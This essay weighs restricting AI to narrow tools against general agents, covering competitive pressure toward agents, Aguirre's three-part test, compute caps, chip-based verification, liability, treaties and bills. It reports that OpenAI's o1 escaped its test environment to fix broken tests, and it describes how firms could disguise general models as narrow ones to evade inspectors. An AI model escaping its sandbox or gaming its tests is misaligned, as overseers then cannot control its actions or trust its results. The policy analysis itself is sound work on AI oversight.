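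Using only narrow systems would also weaken Greenblatt's remedy. A person who wants to know whether a new law, a merger and a change to the pension system add up to a loss of influence needs an adviser that can analyze all three. A protein predictor or a pricing program can't do that, but the general question-answering chatbots that Aguirre would allow might be able to.

### How far the harm could spread

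| Danger | Losses so far | Possible reach | Chance of recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| A poison designed with AI | No known attack | Probably local | Good for society, though not for the victims |
| A virus designed with AI | No known attack | Worldwide | Uncertain |
| A trading crash | About $1 trillion, for less than an hour | Connected markets | Good, as long as trading can stop |
| Coordinated prices | Higher fuel margins and rents | Any market that uses such software | Good but slow |
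| Slow loss of control | No agreed case | Worldwide | Possibly none |

The best-documented losses are those people could recover from. The evidence for the two dangers that could reach the whole world consists mainly of computer designs, laboratory work on bacteriophages and arguments about how institutions behave. This limited evidence doesn't make them unlikely, and a single release of a virus could do far more harm than many trading crashes combined. But nobody can estimate the probability of either danger by extrapolating from the 2010 crash.

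Markets are also unusual in that an exchange can cancel a trade. Fast interaction would be far more dangerous where nobody can undo the result. On 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite warning system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, had minutes to decide what to tell his superiors, and he told them it was a false alarm. Sunlight on clouds had triggered the warning. The system was as narrow as AlphaFold and had no goals, but it could have contributed to a nuclear war. Petrov suspected an error partly because he thought a real attack would involve far more than five missiles, which the system wasn't built to take into account. If two countries connected such systems directly to their weapons, a false alarm in one could set off the other, and no officer in either country would be there to judge whether the alarm was real.

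Slow loss of control gives people years to react, but that helps only if they notice and still have the means to change course. For example, a city can stop using its burglary software after a bad year if it still employs detectives who can investigate burglaries. If the city dismissed them ten years ago, it may have to keep the software even after everyone agrees that the software doesn't work.

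## Would people keep to tools when agents can do more?

A city would probably come to depend on software for investigating burglaries without ever deciding to. It would replace a few detectives each year because the software cost less, until it had none left. Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous essayist, argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that competition will push people from tools to agents in much the same way. Requiring people to approve each action slows a system down, so anyone who lets it act alone gains an advantage. He also argues that agents will become more intelligent than tools because they can choose what to learn from. If he is right on either point, a future of narrow systems won't last unless people enforce it.

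### The cost of waiting for people

Speeding up drug discovery helps less and less while trials stay slow. Amdahl's law, a rule from computing, describes this effect, which also limits software that has to wait for a person. As the software improves, the person's share of the time grows, and so does the reward for leaving the person out. Gwern uses high-frequency trading as an example, which suits his argument unusually well. Some made-up figures show how much the reward varies:

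| Task | Time without approval | Time for a person to approve | Gain in speed without the person |
|---|---|---|---|
| A share trade | 1 millisecond | 2 seconds | 2,001 times as fast |
| A change to a program | 20 minutes | 20 minutes | Twice as fast |
| A new power line | 2 years | 1 month | 4% |
| A clinical trial | 3 years | 1 week | 0.6% |

A trading firm that waited for human approval would lose trades to faster competitors, but a drug company would hardly notice the delay. The competitive pressure to use agents is therefore strongest in markets, software and war, and much weaker in the work on medicines and power grids that supporters of narrow AI have in mind. The pressure grows if a person has to approve every small step. A thousand one-day approvals, for example, would add almost three years to the power line project.

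People can also make the results worse. In "advanced chess", a person and a program play as a team. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, the program suggested moves and people picked among them. According to Gwern, from about 2007 human mistakes increasingly decided the games, even trivial ones like clicking on the wrong square. The same can happen at work. Suppose an AI system makes 100 mistakes in 100,000 decisions. A reviewer who catches half of them but overrules one correct decision in 1,000 removes 50 mistakes and adds about 100. The reviewer is still worth keeping if a few of those 50 mistakes would have been disasters.

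Gwern adds that customers would rather have a task done for them than get advice on how to do it. They want to be driven to their destination, for example, and good directions are only a substitute. He accepts that laws, fear of rare disasters and the risk of many copies of an agent failing together could slow or even stop the spread of agents, but he expects the pressure to use them to remain.

### Do agents also learn better?

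An agent can do everything a tool can, because it can answer a question and take no other action. Gwern concludes that the best agent must be at least as good as the best tool, provided the agent has enough data to learn when acting helps. He expects the agent to be better, because a system that chooses its own data learns faster. Suppose an engineer wants to find the temperature at which a seal fails, to within 0.1% of the possible range. Testing at evenly spaced temperatures takes about 1,000 seals. A system that picks each temperature after seeing the last result can halve the remaining range every time, so it needs ten.

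Gwern finds similar choices at every level of AI. A network can choose which parts of its input to focus on, how long to compute, which examples to train on and how to design a better network. AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, first learned to predict human moves and reached professional level. It became superhuman only by playing against itself, which took it into positions that had never come up in human games.

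Most of these choices don't require an agent in the sense that matters for safety. A network that decides which words of a sentence to examine doesn't choose them for their effects on the world. AlphaGo played its practice games inside a computer, and a person can use the finished program just to suggest moves. The seal-testing program could tell the engineer which temperature to try next, and the engineer could easily handle ten such requests. Gwern's argument is stronger where learning takes thousands of physical attempts. A robot arm that moves at random almost never grips anything, so a fixed set of recordings of its movements would contain hardly any successes to learn from.

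Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard, replied to Gwern that tools and agents specialise more than they compete. He didn't deny that people would build useful agents, but he thought most of the intelligence would come from training very large models to predict fixed data, a hard method to beat for turning computation into ability. In GPT-3.5, he wrote, training the predictor took 99.9% of the computation, and a light "adapter" turned the predictor into a chatbot. His figure is out of date because developers have since spent a much larger share on reinforcement learning, though they still begin with large-scale prediction.

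Barak's reply weakens Gwern's claim about intelligence, but it also implies that a tools-only rule would be harder to keep. If a model cost $100 million and its costs were split in the same proportions as GPT-3.5's, the adapter would cost $100,000. Many people who couldn't afford to train a predictor could afford to turn a stolen or published one into an agent.

### One general model for many jobs

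In 2023 Matthew Barnett, who works on AI forecasting, described a different pressure on narrow systems, the cost of training each one separately. Many readers had taken Drexler to predict that developers would train a separate system for each job, although Barnett allowed that Drexler may not have meant this. Developers instead train one large general model, called a foundation model, and adapt it cheaply to each job. Suppose a separate system costs $1 trillion to train, while a general model costs $999 billion plus $1 billion for each adaptation. The first job costs $1 trillion either way, but ten jobs cost $10 trillion with separate systems and $1.009 trillion with a general model.

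Barnett still expected specialised products, because small models are cheaper to run. He also expected that only a few companies could afford a competitive foundation model, which would give inspectors fewer places to visit.

In *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, Drexler answers that AI has developed much as he expected. He points out that the best results increasingly come from compound systems, in which several models and other programs work together. Since he never required the parts to be narrow, a general model that fills many roles fits his picture. This defends his forecast but not von Wendt's. Drexler also expects AI to replace whole processes and bypass inflexible organisations. Competitors could easily bypass an organisation whose staff insist on choosing among plans, which is close to Gwern's point.

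### What people had chosen by late 2026

Gwern was largely right about what people would buy. General agents were in wide use by late 2026. The research group Epoch AI estimated in *Data Insights* that the capacity to run them had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while total computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold. It based this estimate on chip sales and a performance index, so it measures how much work agents could do, not how much they did.

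Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that about 88% of its code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). A contribution could range from one sentence of instructions to a complete rewrite, so the figure doesn't show that people approved each step. But it does show that a leading developer with good reason to save time hadn't yet found a way to leave people out of most code changes.

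When Karnofsky proposed tool AI in 2012, people could have kept to tools by not building agents. Keeping to narrow AI now requires governments to restrict agents that companies already sell and customers already rely on.

### Aguirre's three-part test

*Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) proposes restrictions that depend on a system's autonomy, generality and intelligence. A system is strong in autonomy if it can carry out long tasks in the world without much human oversight, or if somebody could easily make it do so. It is strong in generality if it can do many tasks it wasn't trained for, and strong in intelligence if it matches human experts at what it does best. Aguirre considers the combination of all three the most dangerous, and his rules get stricter as a system gains more of them. Many of the rules require a safety case, a documented argument that a system is safe enough.

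| Strong in | Example | Before training | Before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Spam filter | No requirements | No requirements |
| One | AlphaFold | No requirements | Possibly a safety case, depending on the use |
| Two | Chatbot with expert knowledge that only answers | Registration | Safety case and independent audits |
| All three | General agent that works at expert level | Government approval of a safety plan | Safety case that guarantees limits on harm, with an off switch nobody can remove |

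GPT-6 Astra, which worked through research problems in physics by itself, would probably be strong in all three. Aguirre also suggests stricter rules for some especially risky uses. An expert system for virology, for example, would face more scrutiny even if it is narrow and only answers questions.

An inspector could test intelligence with expert-level problems, and generality with jobs the developer didn't train the system to do. Autonomy is harder to measure because it depends on what customers add. A customer can easily turn a capable chatbot into an agent by adding a scaffold, so Aguirre's definition would count the chatbot as autonomous even before anyone adds one. He admits that strengthening one property tends to strengthen the others, and that a very general and capable system may be hard to keep passive. The row for expert chatbots that only answer questions could therefore be almost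 empty, although those are among the tools he most wants to allow.

### Limits on computing

If the rules limited computing power, inspectors would not have to judge what a system can do. Aguirre would ban models that take more than 10²⁷ FLOP (single arithmetic operations) to train and systems that run faster than 10²⁰ FLOP per second. A computer running at that speed would reach the training limit in about 116 days.

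Large amounts of computing are hard to hide, because one company makes the machines that etch advanced chips and another makes most of the chips. Manufacturers could also build controls into the chips. A chip could stop working unless a regulator kept renewing its licence, or connect only to chips on an approved list. Its response time could also show roughly where it is. If it answers a signed message within two milliseconds, it must be within 300 kilometres of the sender, because no signal travels faster than light.

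When Aguirre proposed the cap, no training run had reached it. The largest run that Epoch AI lists, for the 2025 model Grok 4, used about half the compute the cap allows. The compute used in training runs had been growing about fivefold a year, doubling about every five months, so developers may well have passed the cap without disclosing it. Aguirre concedes that a cap this high probably wouldn't prevent a disruptive AGI. He intends it mainly to stop superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability.

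*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, proposes a treaty that would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, a thousandth of Aguirre's cap. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would require approval and monitoring. AlphaFold's training used too little computation to need approval or monitoring. Scher, Abecassis and their colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Karnofsky criticised under its earlier name.

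Scher and colleagues set the limit low partly because training methods keep improving. Each year, developers need only about a third as much computation as the year before to reach a given level of ability. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁷ FLOP to train today will take 10²⁴ in a little over six years. They would therefore also restrict research into better training methods. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for this research, so inspectors could interview them and rely on whistleblowers.

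Their treaty would also forbid anyone to keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, a common AI chip, outside monitored sites. Sixteen H100s would need about two years at full speed to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. But after four more years of research progress at the usual rate, the same chips could produce an equally capable model in nine days. The limit on chips would therefore keep working only if the limit on research also held.

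Most AI computing probably isn't used for frontier AI, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute*, so inspectors would have to look well beyond the leading developers. The treaty would also let people keep using existing models, so it would probably freeze general agents at about their present level, while von Wendt's future would require removing them.

### Passing off a general model as a narrow one

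Suppose a company trains a general model, adds a filter that refuses every request except to check contracts, and registers the result as a contract-checking system. A test of the finished product would find a narrow system, even though removing the filter would leave a general one.

An inspector would learn more from how the company trained the system. If a system has learned only from protein sequences and shapes, it can't have learned contract law. Aguirre suggests chips that produce cryptographic proof of the code, data and computation behind a training run, so an inspector wouldn't have to take the company's word. The inspector could also train the system further on unrelated jobs. If it learned to translate novels and plan deliveries with a thousandth of the original computation, it probably wasn't narrow before the extra training.

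Many products from honest companies would fail this inspection too, because adapting a general model to contracts costs far less than training a contract system from scratch, according to Barnett's figures. Regulators would have to ban these cheap products or accept that many "narrow" ones contain a general model. Scher and colleagues make exceptions for safe, application-specific AI such as self-driving cars, but exempting an application doesn't settle whether it may contain a general model.

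A company could also train a small model on a large model's answers. Aguirre's accounting adds the large model's computation to the small one's total, which prevents this workaround if inspectors can trace the answers. Tracing them would be difficult, since the company could mix the answers with human writing and claim that people wrote everything.

In the hardest case, the developer deceives no one, but a customer buys several approved tools and connects them into a loop, as the parcel company did. A good tool might recommend this, as Armstrong argued. The loop might need less computing than a video game, so a cap on computing would never catch it. Inspectors would have to examine the customers' own software, and there are far more customers than developers.

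Developers may also get agents when they want tools. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, warns that AI systems tend to behave more like agents as developers train them to be more effective. It gives the example of OpenAI's o1, which escaped its test environment to fix broken tests. But o1 was a general model that OpenAI had trained to solve hard problems, so the example is weak evidence about systems like AlphaFold.

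### Making developers pay

Liability would give developers their own reasons to choose tools, which would reduce the need for inspectors. Under Aguirre's proposal, developers would pay for any harm caused by a system that is strong in all three properties, even if nobody could prove carelessness. Narrow, weak or passive systems would stay under the ordinary rule, which usually requires the victim to show fault. American law already applies the stricter rule to companies that transport explosives or radioactive waste.

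Suppose an agent would earn a company $50 million a year more than a tool, but has a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of causing $100 billion of damage. The expected damage is $100 million a year, so a company that had to pay for all of it would sell the tool. But a company worth $5 billion can't lose more than that, so its own expected loss is only $5 million a year, and it would sell the agent.

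Aguirre would therefore add personal liability for executives, with criminal penalties in the worst cases, and let judges stop dangerous work before it does harm. He accepts that liability isn't the right way to prevent very large risks. Liability would also make the label "narrow" worth a great deal of money. To claim the label, a developer would need an approved agency or auditor to accept its safety case, and that agency or auditor would face the same problem as the inspector in recognising a disguised general model.

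### Scenarios, statements and laws

Foresight Institute's *AI Pathways* describes a world that has chosen AI tools over agents. Linda Petrini and Beatrice Erkers wrote the scenario, which runs to 2035, after interviewing experts. In it, people use advanced, controllable systems, often narrow in scope, to speed up progress without replacing human judgement. The scenario is neither a prediction nor a set of rules, so inspectors could not use it to check a system until somebody defined how much agency is too much.

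The experts' support for tool AI was also limited. When the Foresight Institute announced the scenario on a forum, a commenter noted that nearly every expert had preferred tool AI "at least for the near term". In the commenter's own survey on the same forum, only one of 39 votes was for banning agents. Someone from the project replied that people had mostly seen tool AI as an interim stage that would leave AGI as an option for later.

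The best-known public appeal concerns superintelligence rather than agents. Semafor's *New petition calls for ban on AI “superintelligence”* (2025) reported that hundreds of public figures called on 22 October 2025 for a ban on research that could lead to it. The Future of Life Institute, which organised the statement, had asked for a six-month pause in 2023, which developers ignored. Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, gives the conditions for lifting the ban as "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and strong public support. Several signatories asked for controllable tools instead. In the institute's poll, 64% of Americans opposed developing superintelligence before scientists agree that it is safe.

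The statement would still allow a general agent as capable as a good human expert, because it defines superintelligence as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. An inspector could confirm that a system meets this definition only after somebody had built it. Scher and colleagues give this as a reason to limit training in advance, since controlling a dangerous model that already exists requires much more intrusive checks.

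In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill in the US Congress that goes further. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* would ban any system that matches or exceeds human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that somebody could easily modify to do so. Because the ban includes systems that only match human performance, it could cover general systems that people already use. The clause about modification would prevent developers from evading the ban by adding a removable filter. The bill would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had written safety rules. Individuals who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years.

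The bill also bans systems with certain warning signs, such as the ability to deceive people or help design biological weapons, according to Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). An inspector could test for these more easily than for superintelligence, and the weapons test could catch a narrow tool with no agency. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, gave the bill little chance in a Republican Congress. Democrats won control of Congress in November, but President Trump, who can veto a bill, had resisted calls for more oversight.

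Four nonprofits have also gone to court. On 12 November 2026, they asked a judge in San Francisco to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI company from developing or releasing new models (Swenson, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, 2026). They rely on California's unfair competition law and argue that developing AGI is itself unlawful (Bot Mutiny, *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI*, 2026). No court had ruled on this by mid-November. Compliance with an order against new models would be fairly easy to check, but the order would leave existing agents in use and wouldn't bind developers outside the case.

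### What a defector would gain

If every trading firm waits two seconds for approval, the first firm to stop waiting beats the others to every trade. A firm gains more from breaking the rule when more of its competitors follow it. Countries have a similar problem. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused but nobody enforced the pause elsewhere, another developer would probably catch up within a couple of years. Trump told the United Nations in September 2026 that "whoever wins superintelligence wins", and a leader who believes this has a strong reason to break a pause.

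Drexler thinks that abundance could weaken this reason, because a larger share matters less when everyone becomes much richer. Suppose a country owns half the world's resources, and AI could multiply the total by 1,000. The country can cooperate and keep half of the new total, or race for 90% of it. If it loses the race, it keeps only what it has today. If each doubling of its resources is worth the same to the country, racing is worthwhile only if its chance of winning is above 92%. But if it values every additional unit equally, a 56% chance is enough. Drexler also warns in *Framework for a Hypercapable World* that abundance doesn't provide security, since a rival could turn its wealth into weapons. For security, he relies on countries being able to verify one another's conduct and build strong defences.

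Aguirre doubts that a defector would gain anything. On the Keep The Future Human website, he describes an AGI race between the United States and China as a race to decide which country superintelligence gets first. If he is right, cheating is irrational, but his argument deters only leaders who agree with him. For the others, Scher and colleagues propose sanctions and, if those fail, stronger measures to disrupt the project. A large project would be hard to hide, since the biggest AI data centre that Epoch AI lists draws about 1.1 gigawatts, as much as a large nuclear reactor produces. A small project that used better methods would be much easier to hide.

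### Why restraint might hold

Some customers will give up some capability to keep control. A hospital may want a radiologist to remain responsible for a diagnosis, and an electricity company may prefer a planner that can't change the grid by itself. Gwern's own list of obstacles includes the fear of rare disasters, which insurers and regulators share. For slow projects such as drug trials, human approval adds so little delay that even a small gain in safety would justify it.

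Countries have also refrained from developing some technologies. Aguirre points out that no army has created cloned or genetically engineered soldiers, although this is probably possible. He adds that armies chose not to do this, and that efforts to prevent great powers from developing something they badly want have a poor record. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty against biological weapons and then ran a huge secret programme to make them. That treaty had no inspectors, whereas inspectors under an AI treaty could at least count chips.

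The agreement to protect the ozone layer is a more hopeful example, because the banned chemicals were profitable and in everyday use. Countries signed it in 1987 and have since ended nearly all production of them. Manufacturers could sell substitutes that did the same jobs, which helped greatly. Narrow systems are already good substitutes for general agents in weather forecasting and breast screening, so little would be lost by banning general agents in those fields. They are much poorer substitutes in programming and mathematics, and the companies that build general agents would lose the most from a ban.
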